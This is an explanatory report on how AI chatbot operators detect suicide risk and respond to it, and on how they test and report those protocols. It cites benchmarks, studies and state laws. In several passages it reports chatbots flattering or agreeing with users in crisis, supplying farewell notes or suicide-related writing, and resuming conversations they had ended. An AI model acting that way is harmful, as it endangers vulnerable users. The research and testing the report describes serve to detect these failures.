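An alert to a parent or friend can bring help from someone who knows the user and can reach them in person. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced alerts to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when their teenagers discuss suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. A person reviews each flagged conversation before Meta sends an alert, and the company will "err on the side of caution" when a teenager's intent is unclear, according to Good Morning America.

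That policy will catch more teenagers in danger, but it will also expose some who were joking or writing fiction. The parent may be part of the reason the teenager is in danger, or may learn something the teenager had not chosen to tell them, such as their sexuality. A teenager who has been through one false alarm can easily move to an app that alerts nobody. An operator can reduce this risk by telling teenagers at the start what triggers an alert and what their parents will see.

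Human review can stop a false alarm before it reaches the user's family, but it requires a stranger to read the conversation. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA protects a therapist's notes, but Saltz and Leibowicz found no equivalent protection for what people tell chatbots. Reviewers at OpenAI and Meta decide whether to send an alert but don't talk to the user, so the review doesn't help someone who needs company right away.

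Emergency services are the only option that can physically reach a person who is already injured or about to be, but they may also do the most harm. In a welfare check, police visit someone who may be in danger. Saltz and Leibowicz report that people with experience of suicidal crises described such interventions as fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear that a call will end in involuntary hospitalization. If chatbots gained the same reputation, the most frightened users might be the first to stop disclosing suicidal thoughts to them.

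Predictions of suicide are also too weak to justify sending the police to everyone a system labels high-risk. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, estimated that only three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. The argument for emergency help is much stronger when a user describes a plan and says they will act tonight. Even then, the operator needs to know where the user is, and it may have only an email address.

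In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that made such referrals as of early 2026. Meta said in July that it was building ways to alert first responders when someone appears to be at imminent risk of suicide.

A referral to a helpline doesn't rule out a police visit either. A counselor who believes a caller is in immediate danger may call emergency services, although the 988 network reports that this happens in under 2% of contacts. An operator that describes the helpline as confidential should mention this exception.

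### What the operators have published

Most large operators now refer users to a crisis line. They differ in how they present the referral and in whether anyone besides the user learns of the danger.

| Operator | Response | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Banner with local helplines; link to a safety-planning tool | No repeat banner for about two hours |
| Character.AI | Referral to the national lifeline | The user has to make the contact |
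| CHAI | Refused or replaced reply; crisis notification | A refusal may feel like rejection |
| Google (Gemini) | One-touch hotline access that stays visible | No published definition of a "potential crisis" |
| Inflection AI (Pi) | Acknowledges distress, encourages support, gives local resources | The user has to make the contact |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Alerts to parents after human review | Only for teenagers under parental supervision |
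| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Local helplines; alerts to a parent or chosen contact | Alerts require setup in advance |
| xAI (Grok) | Crisis resources | Reportedly inconsistent |

Anthropic has published one of the fuller protocols. It covers users who express suicidal thoughts, people who ask how to help someone else, and fiction centered on suicide. Anthropic calls its methods evidence-based but names no clinical scale and gives no sensitivity or specificity. The protocol includes no alert to a chosen contact and no emergency step. Anthropic has internal procedures for assessing how specific and imminent the risk is when a concern reaches it in other ways, such as a report from another user. It doesn't explain what its staff do if they conclude that someone is about to die.

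Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) cites California's companion chatbot law by section number. Pi's and Claude's referrals both come through ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified helplines. OpenAI also points users to that directory, Find A Helpline. Sharing a directory saves each company from checking hundreds of numbers. But an outdated entry could appear in several chatbots at once, so an operator should test the numbers itself in the countries where it has the most users.

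In February 2026, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's Gemini redirected users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when it classified a prompt as highly likely to concern suicide or self-harm. The April design allows the conversation to continue alongside the hotline option. Clinical experts helped Google with the design, but the company published no results from testing it on users. Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, a bioethicist at Santa Clara University, told KQED that he wanted proof that developers follow clinically validated guidelines, and asked who makes the decision when a crisis comes up.

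A small operator that builds on another company's model can't assume that the model comes with crisis referrals. Meta offers developers who use its Llama models a safety model, Llama Guard, that recognizes suicide and self-harm content, but the developers decide whether to turn on blocking or banners. A companion app could therefore run on a model whose maker has a published self-harm policy and still show users no crisis referral.

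xAI's acceptable use policy prohibits using Grok to promote or facilitate harm to human life, including the user's own. That is a rule about content and doesn't commit the company to any particular response when a user is in distress. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok, it directed users to help only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm.

### How ChatGPT alerts a trusted contact

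OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which alerts an adult the user has chosen in advance, is the most detailed escalation procedure any of these companies has published for adults. The user can name only one person, who must be at least 18 (19 in South Korea). An email address is required, and OpenAI strongly recommends adding a phone number. The feature works only on personal ChatGPT accounts, not work or university ones.

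The invitation describes the role and gives the user's name and email address. If the invited person declines or lets the invitation expire, OpenAI tells the user, who can then choose someone else. Either side can end the arrangement later.

According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, before a reviewer sees a conversation or an alert goes out, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify their trusted contact. The warning respects the user's autonomy and may prompt them to reach out first. But it also gives someone who doesn't want to be found time to put the phone down or tell the contact that everything is fine.

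OpenAI's sample alert says that the system may have misread the conversation and that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe. It advises the contact to call emergency services or a helpline if they fear immediate danger. The alert leaves out the chat, so the contact won't know whether the user mentioned a passing wish to be dead or a plan for that evening.

OpenAI has not published how often it meets its one-hour target for reviews. Even when it meets the target, the contact may be asleep or at work. The company says the feature is not an emergency service, and an operator that copied it could not rely on it for users who may act within minutes.

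The descriptions also differ on what triggers an alert. The launch announcement in May referred to self-harm, while the help page refers to suicide. A user who self-harms without wanting to die may therefore not trigger an alert, although the state crisis laws cover self-harm as well as suicide.

When NPR asked OpenAI for figures for an August 2026 report, the company did not say how many people had opted in or how often it had sent alerts, only that it had seen "good adoption". Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, called the feature a small step in the right direction. She pointed out that a user can switch to an account with no contact, and that an unaccepted invitation could add to the user's stress. She would rather have a trained person join the conversation.

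### Whether crisis lines help the people who call

Crisis lines seem to help their callers. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centers at the start and end of their calls. The callers were significantly less suicidal by the end, and their hopelessness and psychological pain continued to fall over the following weeks. However, only 380 took part in the follow-up, and the study had no comparison group. People often call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better a few weeks later anyway.

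Researchers can't ethically leave suicidal callers unanswered to create a comparison group, but they can compare trained and untrained counselors. *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that randomized when centers received a training course. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls from suicidal people at 17 centers. Callers who reached a trained counselor were more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end. This is stronger evidence that the conversation itself helps, because time alone would have helped both groups equally. Neither study shows how many deaths the calls prevented.

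Anthropic tells users on its help page that studies "consistently show" that crisis counseling reduces distress. That is a fair summary for people who reach a counselor, but it doesn't mean that showing a banner reduces distress, because most people who see one may never call.

### How many people use the number they are shown

The most relevant trial took place on Koko, a peer-support app whose maker now supplies the safety-planning tool linked from Claude. It is reported in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019). A classifier identified users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app referred them to crisis services. Only 21.8% said they were "very likely" to use the referrals. Those who were reluctant most often said that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too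 intense.

The researchers randomly assigned some users to a short automated exchange that asked what was keeping them from using crisis services and responded to that obstacle. When the app followed up several hours later, this group reported 23% more use of crisis services than the group without the exchange. But only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up, and those who had used a service may have been more willing to reply. The result also relies on self-reports rather than helpline records.

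Even so, operators could easily build on the trial by testing whether a user who "just wants to chat" responds better to a text line than to a phone number. The chatbot could also ask which they would prefer. However, Koko's users had come to the app for emotional support, while someone in a romance with a companion character may see a referral as an attempt to get rid of them.

There is very little direct evidence on whether chatbot referrals help. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned users of a companion chatbot to different crisis referrals and measured whether they contacted a counselor or were safer afterward. Neither Anthropic's protocol nor Google's announcement gives the share of users shown a helpline who then contact it. Partnership on AI lists measuring "outcomes that actually matter" as one of the field's open problems and warns that some legal mandates may lack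 supporting evidence.

Individual cases show that a referral can fail, but not how often, because people whom a referral helped rarely appear in news reports or lawsuits. ChatGPT recommended 988 to the woman in NPR's report, but nobody knows whether she contacted it before she died. Google said that Gemini had repeatedly referred a 36-year-old man to a crisis hotline before his death.

An operator can count how many users tap the hotline button, but a tap doesn't prove that anyone answered, and the count misses users who call later from another phone. If a helpline cooperates, the operator could use a dedicated number or link and receive the total number of completed contacts without learning who made them.

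Raising that figure may matter more than improving detection further. The app in the earlier example flags 1,350 of 1,500 at-risk conversations a month. If each involves a different person and 5% of those who see a referral contact a counselor, about 68 people do so each month. Perfect detection would raise this to 75. Doubling the share who make contact, with detection unchanged, would raise it to 135.

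## Testing how the chatbot responds

An operator can test its crisis protocol before anyone in danger depends on it by sending the chatbot messages from an imaginary user in distress and grading the replies. This shows whether the chatbot refers the user to a crisis line and how it behaves before and after the referral, but not whether a real person would call. Most published tests cover general assistants, so operators of companion apps can rely on their methods more than on their scores.

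### What DistressBench found

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by researchers at the AI data company Scale AI, is one of the most detailed tests so far. The researchers gave 25 general models the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress, and graded their replies. They did not test companion products.

News reports focused on the models' failure to refer users to resources such as hotlines. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reported that in 35% of the conversations the models recognized the distress but failed to make such a referral. The summary of *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) also said that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

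The paper found, more narrowly, that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, its final reply missed at least one of the steps toward outside help that clinicians had specified. A reply that urged the user to see a therapist but left out the crisis line would count as a miss. The researchers then examined 200 of these incomplete conversations, and 94.5% included some route to human help. The other 5.5% included none, which works out to about 2% of all the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis.

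Advice to talk to a friend probably wouldn't satisfy a legal duty to refer users to a crisis service, so for an operator with that duty, the most relevant figure is how often the model never named a crisis line or an emergency service. This happened in 23% of the 200 conversations, which is about 8% of the conversations where a model recognized the crisis, assuming that the complete replies all named one. Both estimates are rough because a language model did the first round of coding and a researcher independently rechecked only 20 conversations. Some scenarios also concern grief or fear of death, which might not trigger the legal duty.

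The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the weighted criteria for harmless replies but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation (practical steps to reduce the user's distress). Among the 23 kinds of situation, the models scored lowest on self-injury without suicidal intent, averaging 62.8%, so an operator that tests only responses to suicide risk could miss its chatbot's weakest area.

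Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest overall, meeting 88.4% of the weighted criteria against a median of 71.4%. It also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 across the models. When the researchers adjusted for length, it fell from first place to seventh. That adjustment may be too harsh, since a crisis line and a safety plan take up space. But a person in crisis may not read 747 words, and the criteria don't penalize a model for putting the phone number in the middle of a long reply.

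Some of the omissions seem fixable. The best model reached 74.6% on de-escalation, far above the median. The researchers showed 22 models their own failed replies beside replies that met the criterion. The models usually chose their own, but most could pick out the better reply once they were given the criterion. An operator could try writing the missing step into the model's instructions but would have to test the result. When the researchers gave models back their own explanation of what was missing and asked them to try again, only 53% of the new replies met the criterion.

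### How to build a response test

#### Writing the scenarios

For the fantasy app, a clinician might write a brief about a 19-year-old who has talked with the knight every evening for a month, is at high risk, and will only hint at it unless the knight asks.

The test also needs users who are not at risk, such as a novelist working on a sad chapter. Without them, a chatbot that showed the helpline to everyone would get a perfect score. VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation from researchers at the mental health company Spring Health, includes simulated users without suicide risk and lowers a chatbot's score for flagging them as at risk.

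In DistressBench, licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages and were told to include imperfect grammar and sudden changes of mood. Clinicians know how patients talk to them, but people may write differently to a chatbot. To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, used information from the companies it was testing. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations.

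An operator could do the same with its own data. A test based only on conversations that the operator's classifier had flagged would leave out the kinds of wording the classifier misses, so the test should also include patterns from missed cases that reviewers found by sampling unflagged conversations.

#### Deciding what counts as a pass

"Responds appropriately" is too vague for two graders to apply consistently, so Rein and colleagues broke each scenario into 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply gives the 988 number. A language model drafted most of the criteria, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added 1,731 of their own. They also weighted each criterion from 1 to 20. A conversation's score is the total weight of the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

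Suppose the clinician sets these weights for the 19-year-old:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the 988 number | 18 |
| Acknowledges her pain without agreeing that things are hopeless | 12 |
| Asks whether she is safe | 10 |
| Suggests one step to calm down | 6 |
| Explains that the chatbot is not a clinician | 4 |

A reply that does everything except give a crisis line number scores 32 out of 50, or 64%. If that score were averaged with hundreds of higher ones, the failure would barely show, even though the referral is the part the law requires.

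VERA-MH rates a chatbot on five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, holding a supportive conversation and respecting the limits of AI. The worst behavior on each dimension determines the rating for that dimension, so a chatbot that gives no crisis resources when the user needs them gets "high potential for harm" on guiding the user to human care, even if its replies are kind. An operator can use weighted scores to improve the chatbot's replies, but it should separately report the share of at-risk scenarios with a correct referral.

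#### Choosing the length of the conversation

A test with single messages takes little effort to run or repeat, but it can't show whether a chatbot drops the subject after giving the crisis hotline number once.

Longer tests can use a fixed script or a simulated user. DistressBench has 419 scripted conversations, nearly all with exactly three user messages. Every model receives the same words, which makes comparisons fair, but the script can't adapt to the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot asks whether the user is safe, the next scripted message may not answer. On average, models scored 68.5% on these conversations and 74.2% on single messages. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models got worse as the conversation went on or the longer scenarios were harder.

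A simulated user can answer the chatbot's questions. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports 90 such conversations for VERA-MH, using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each conversation was limited to 20 turns or 4,000 words. Clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism and for how well they showed the intended risk and openness. If a simulated user is supposed to be guarded but reveals too much, the test is too easy.

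The operator must also decide which replies count. Rein and colleagues graded only the last reply in each conversation. Of the 200 conversations they examined, about a fifth of the multi-turn ones had an earlier reply that offered a way to get help and a last reply that didn't. Calling this a missing referral seems harsh, because the user could scroll up and find it. But a test of Oregon's duty to intervene further has to grade what comes after the referral. The simplest solution is to record both the referral and what follows it.

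Testers should also keep sending messages after the chatbot ends the conversation. In an early test by Heston, 88% of the chatbots resumed the conversation after shutting it down over worsening suicidality, according to the review *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*. Those chatbots are out of date, but a current one could fail in the same way, and a test that stopped at the shutdown would miss it.

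#### Grading the replies

Clinicians are the natural graders, but they don't always agree, and some of their agreement is luck. Researchers correct for this with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three clinicians who checked DistressBench's grading agreed on 83.4% of judgments. Chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement, so kappa was (83.4 − 54) / (100 − 54), or 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

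Kappa can be misleading when nearly every answer is the same. The clinicians gave the same verdict on 92.8% of the criteria about disclaimers, such as that the chatbot is not a clinician, but kappa was only 0.27. Models almost never included the disclaimers, so two graders who nearly always answered "no" would have agreed on most criteria by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. An operator should report the raw agreement alongside kappa.

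Paying clinicians to read tens of thousands of replies is too expensive, so most large tests use a language model to grade them. Rein and colleagues used three models and took the majority verdict. The panel's agreement with individual clinicians was 0.73, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. A majority vote removes some of the noise in any one grader's decisions, so the higher figure doesn't mean the panel is more expert than the clinicians. In the VERA-MH study, which used a similar statistic, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, so graders from elsewhere might apply the criteria differently.

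Agreement on a checklist also doesn't prove that the checklist captures good care. When clinicians working on DistressBench rated whether they would send a reply to a user, they barely agreed, with a kappa of about 0.05. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, only slightly more than the 58.2% met by those they wouldn't send. The clinicians had just as much trouble agreeing on whether each reply in a conversation was safe, so an operator should be wary of any report that names the exact message at which a chatbot became unsafe.

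### What other tests found

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, through its real web interface. OpenAI launched the product in January 2026 to advise people on health questions, including how urgently they need care. The researchers wrote seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, one with medical findings such as normal blood tests and one without. They sent each of the 14 versions 16 times, changing details such as the patient's race and sex.

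The banner linking to the 988 lifeline appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes, and never in 160 attempts with the other 10. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message described only his symptoms, but never when the researchers added normal test results, although his risk was the same. The banner was also less reliable for patients who had thought of a method than for one who had not, which is the opposite of what a clinician would want.

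According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI objected that people are supposed to use the product in longer conversations with follow-up questions. This is a fair criticism of the study's findings on how urgently the product told patients to seek care, because the prompt forced it to choose one of four levels. It is a weaker defense of the banner, since a user who has already disclosed suicidal thoughts shouldn't need to answer more questions before seeing a helpline. But the researchers counted only banners, so some replies without one may still have recommended professional help.

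The most comprehensive test of gradual harm uses a framework called SIM-VAIL. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and insecure attachment, with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky act or treating the chatbot as the only companion the user needs. Each simulated user talked three times with each of nine general models, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

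Concerning behavior tended to increase as the conversations went on. It was lowest in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and highest in Grok 4, and newer models were generally safer, except for the Grok models. All nine models tested are now old. The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warned against reading the results as rates in ordinary use. The university also reported that replacing one concerning reply early in a conversation made later exchanges safer, which is a good reason for an operator to grade the replies before an explicit disclosure as well as those after it.

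SIM-VAIL only partly tests crisis response. None of its five vulnerabilities is suicide risk, although the scoring includes failures to respond properly to self-harm. A model did the scoring, and in the preprint a psychiatrist on the research team checked its validity. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, added a validation study with clinician annotators. The university described the agreement as substantial.

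Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with dozens of models. Newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide openly, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or suicide-related creative writing when the user's distress should have been clear. Axios reported that the same reply often suggested seeking support and then supplied what the user had asked for. A test that only looks for a hotline number would pass that reply, so the grader needs to check the whole reply.

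The company Mpathic tested AI models with 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long and designed by a group of 50 clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases. They did less well in a separate test on eating disorders, which matters in Washington and Georgia because those states' crisis laws extend to eating disorders or related self-harm. Older users may also need separate scenarios. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

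A much-quoted 2025 study by Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski found that none of 29 chatbots responded adequately to rising suicide risk. The researchers based their messages on the Columbia scale and checked, among other things, whether the chatbot gave emergency contact information. They rated 15 chatbots marginal, meaning they met a relaxed standard, and 14 inadequate. Some of the 29 were general-purpose chatbots, although reports often describe them all as mental health chatbots. The adequate rating depended on the full list of criteria, so the finding doesn't mean that none of the chatbots gave a referral.

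### How little the tests show about companion apps

Few of these tests include a product that people use mainly for companionship.

| Test | Products | Form of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues | 25 general models | Single messages and short scripts |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Nine general models | Simulated users, up to ten turns |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Three general models | Simulated users, up to 20 turns |
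| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | Single messages in the web app |
| Pichowicz and colleagues | 29 general and mental health chatbots | Standard messages with rising risk |
| *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* | Seven chatbots, including Character.AI and Replika | Scripted scenarios, graded by therapists |

The last study in the table, published in 2025, is the most relevant to companion apps. Only three of the seven chatbots it tested gave a specific phone number. The Character.AI chatbot named a suicide prevention hotline, but not in its first reply after the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and the user couldn't tap the number to call it. Replika said there were "many reasons to stick around", which the therapists considered unhelpful. Both companies may have changed their products since then, and a single scenario is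 weak evidence of how often either chatbot fails.

There is even less evidence about teenagers. DistressBench's average scores were almost the same for users under 18 (70.7%) and adults (71.0%), but its criteria did not cover the different kinds of help a minor might need. Voss reported that the testing company Vals AI found safety errors in nearly 30% of simulated conversations about teenagers' mental health. Voss misdescribed the DistressBench result, so an operator should check Vals AI's own results before relying on the 30% figure. Common Sense Media used teenage accounts when it found late or missing parent alerts in ChatGPT for Teens, but that product is a general assistant, not a companion chatbot.

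A proper test of a companion app would use accounts registered to, say, a 15-year-old, some of them linked to a parent's account. The tester would record what appears in the chat, what reaches the parent's phone and how long it takes to arrive. Checking only the model's replies wouldn't show whether the operator sent the parent an alert.

### Why 600 test runs may count as only 60

Suppose the fantasy app's operator runs 600 test conversations and the referral appears every time. By the rule of three, the failure rate is very likely below 3/600, or 0.5%. This calculation is valid only if the 600 results are independent. It was valid for the 600 Ash conversations because the researchers drew them at random.

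If the operator wrote 60 scenarios and ran each one ten times, the 600 results may not be independent, because a chatbot that misses a certain hint once may miss it every time. In the extreme case, where each scenario either always passes or always fails, the nine repeats add nothing, and the operator has made only 60 observations. If none of them is a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/60, or 5%, which is ten times the limit for 600 independent results.

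If the chatbot always fails on 4% of the situations that the scenarios are meant to represent, an operator that picks 60 situations at random has a 9% chance (0.96⁶⁰) of missing every situation where it fails. Testing each of the 60 situations 10 times would then give 600 perfect results. If the operator instead tested 600 different situations, it would almost certainly find some failures.

Most chatbots will be somewhere between the two extremes. Statisticians describe how similar the repeats are with a correlation, ρ, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *n* runs in total and *m* runs per scenario, the effective sample size is:

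n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between repeats | Effective sample size | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 109 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 60 | 5% |

If a test produces no failures, the operator has none to compare and needs other evidence to tell which row applies. The ChatGPT Health study suggests caution, because the banner appeared all 16 times for one version of a message and never for the other, which is close to a correlation of 1.

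Large totals in published studies can mislead for the same reason. HealthDay (2025) described a study in which researchers put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each. Each chatbot gave 3,000 answers, but to only 30 different questions. If a chatbot had answered all 3,000 well, the cautious upper limit on its failure rate would be 10%, based on the 30 questions, rather than 0.1%.

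Repeated runs still help find failures that happen only sometimes. If the chatbot fails on a scenario 5% of the time, ten runs have a 40% chance of revealing the failure, compared with 5% for a single run. But with a budget of 600 runs, an operator will usually learn more from running 300 scenarios twice than from running 60 scenarios ten times. The limit on the failure rate applies only to situations like the ones in the test. Clinicians choose scenarios because they are important or difficult, so the results don't directly give the failure rate among real users.

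### Testing the app that people actually use

#### The model and the app

Rein and colleagues sent messages to the models through a programming interface, with a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. This method is quick and allows a fair comparison, but it leaves out whatever the operator has added. For example, DistressBench would mark a Claude reply without a number as a failure even if a user of the Claude app would have seen the helpline banner. The ChatGPT Health study had the opposite limitation, because it counted banners but not referrals in the text. An operator's own test should capture the whole screen, including the reply and any banner.

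The interface used to reach a model can also cause failures. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of DistressBench attempts, apparently because a filter had blocked it. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations with an escalating pattern of distress, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to the model's provider or to the service they used to reach the model. People who use the consumer app may never encounter it, but users of a companion app built on the same interface might, so that app's operator should count empty replies as failures.

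#### Memory and personas

Ramaswamy and colleagues started every test in a new conversation so that earlier answers wouldn't affect later ones. In a companion app, however, earlier conversations are part of the product. After a month of romantic conversation, a character may be less likely to break the romantic mood, or it may respond more seriously to a vague remark because the user has already mentioned losing her job. The operator could test for these effects by sending the same disclosure from new accounts and from accounts with several weeks of conversation, then comparing the replies.

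Longer conversations may well reveal more failures. Scale AI also had testers deliberately try to cause failures in one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, over 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. Eighteen had at least one violation, most often flattering or agreeing with a user in crisis. That isn't a normal failure rate, because the testers were trying to cause failures, but tests that stop after three messages can't find problems that appear later in a conversation.

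A companion app may also have thousands of characters, and a result for one doesn't necessarily apply to another. A character on Character.AI called "Licensed CBT Therapist" had nearly 46 million interactions, according to Digital Health Insights. Users may tell such a character things they wouldn't tell other characters, and its instructions may lead it to attempt therapy instead of referring them to help. The operator should test its most popular characters, those that present themselves as therapists or romantic partners, and a random sample of user-made characters.

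Testing every combination of scenario, character and language quickly becomes impractical. Sixty scenarios with 20 characters in three languages, run five times each, would take 18,000 conversations. The operator could instead write more scenarios and assign each one a random character and language. This covers more situations with the same number of conversations, although it won't give a precise result for any single character.

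#### Languages and phone numbers

DistressBench is in English and assumes American crisis services. In the study of 29 chatbots, the most common error was a wrong emergency number. Wojciech Pichowicz told Science in Poland that many gave American numbers when the user hadn't mentioned a location, and that only slightly more than half gave the correct local number after the user named a country. A grader who only checks that a reply contains a phone number would have passed many of these replies. The tester should set the account's location, write in the local language and check the number against the helpline's own website.

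A translated scenario also needs a clinician who speaks the language. A literal translation may turn an English hint into something nobody would say, or make it so explicit that the chatbot easily recognizes it.

#### Retesting after updates

A test result describes one version of the product. The ChatGPT Health results come from three days in January 2026, and OpenAI may have changed the banner since. The service used for DistressBench withdrew several of the models during the project, so the researchers couldn't repeat parts of their work. An operator should save the model version, the instructions, the classifier's threshold and the date with every result.

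The operator should rerun the test whenever any of these changes, including when its supplier updates the model. If users can create characters, new ones appear every day, so the operator should also test on a regular schedule. The safest time to test is before release. Running the same scenarios on the old and new versions then lets the operator see which ones used to pass and now fail.

An average score can hide such failures. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on DistressBench than its predecessor, Fable 5 (71.6% against 69.4%), but only because it returned fewer empty replies. On the 668 scenarios that both versions answered, the newer version scored 72.6% and the older one 74.9%. An operator that looked only at the average would have released the update without noticing that the replies had become slightly worse.

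The operator also needs some scenarios that the people improving the chatbot haven't seen, or they may tune it to the test. Scale AI keeps half of its 718 conversations private for a similar reason. A small company could have an outside clinician write 50 new scenarios before each major release, then add them to its regular test afterward.

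## Reports and records a regulator can demand

Anyone can read an operator's published protocol and test its chatbot, but most of the evidence about how the protocol performs is in the company's records. A regulator therefore depends on what the law lets it demand, and some of the documents operators must hand over prove very little.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table lists eight kinds of evidence, from the least to the most informative about whether a protocol protects users.

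| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published protocol | What the operator has promised | Whether the system does it |
| Count of referrals | The referral feature ran | Whether the right people saw it |
| Count with a denominator | How often referrals appear, and whether that changes | How many people the system missed |
| Live demonstration | The product responds correctly to certain messages today | Other messages, other days |
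| Internal test results | Performance across many scenarios, and what the operator knew | Performance with real users |
| Incident records | Real failures and how the operator handled them | How common the failures are |
| Sample of de-identified conversations | Roughly how often the system misses real risk | What happened to the user afterward |
| Outcomes | Whether people reached help | Whether the protocol was the reason |

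A published protocol can stay the same while the product changes. If an update disabled the fantasy app's referrals for ten days, its safety page would look the same.

Daily referral counts would reveal that fault, but a yearly total probably wouldn't. Totals are also hard to interpret. When the example app moved to a stricter threshold, its monthly referrals fell by about 90%. A regulator who saw only that drop might conclude that users had become less distressed, even though the app was missing six times as many people at risk as before.

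Dividing referrals by conversations gives a rate that can be compared across months or between apps of different sizes. In the example, the rate falls from 1.13% to 0.11%, which should at least lead a regulator to ask why. The rate alone can't show whether there is a problem, because a real reduction in false alarms could also lower it.

In a live demonstration, an investigator chooses the messages and watches the real product respond. A missing crisis referral is strong evidence that the protocol isn't working. If the referral appears, the investigator learns only that the product handled a few scenarios correctly that day, and learns even less if the operator knew the scenarios in advance.

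Internal tests cover more situations and can also show what the operator knew. Suppose an operator's tests in May found that the chatbot ignored hints of a crisis written in Spanish, and the operator fixed the fault in November. The published protocol and a demonstration in December would not reveal that the operator had known about the fault for six months before fixing it. The regulator needs the results of every test run, because an operator that can choose which results to submit will probably choose the good ones.

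Incident records include complaints, outages, late alerts and deaths the operator has learned of. One well-documented incident proves that the protocol can fail in real use. A low number of incidents is weak evidence of safety, because an operator that hides its complaint button in a settings menu may log fewer failures than one that displays it prominently.

A sample of conversations with names and other identifying details removed is the only item in the table that a regulator can use to estimate how often the system misses real risk. The sample has to include conversations the system didn't flag, and someone other than the operator should choose it. Reading the conversations raises the privacy concerns described earlier, so a regulator should first check whether the operator has already done a credible review of its own.

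Data on user outcomes is the closest measure of what the laws are meant to achieve, but it is also the hardest to obtain. An operator rarely knows what a user did after closing the app. Deaths among users of most apps are too rare to compare from year to year, and a death after a referral doesn't show that the referral was useless. The number of completed contacts at a helpline is a more practical measure.

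### Which states require reports or counts

California's annual report consists mostly of the weakest kinds of evidence. From 1 July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report three things to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

- the number of crisis referrals in the preceding calendar year;
- the protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal ideation;
- the protocols for preventing the chatbot from producing responses about suicidal ideation or actions.

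The law limits the report to these items and forbids including personal information about users. The office will post data from the reports on its website, but SB 243 doesn't give it the power to inspect the records behind the reported numbers. Because operators don't have to report how many conversations they handle in total, a reader can't tell whether 50,000 referrals came from a large app or an oversensitive classifier.

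Washington's referral count goes directly to the public, but it also comes without a total to compare it against. Oregon requires an annual report too. In New York, the attorney general would have to request the evidence in an investigation.

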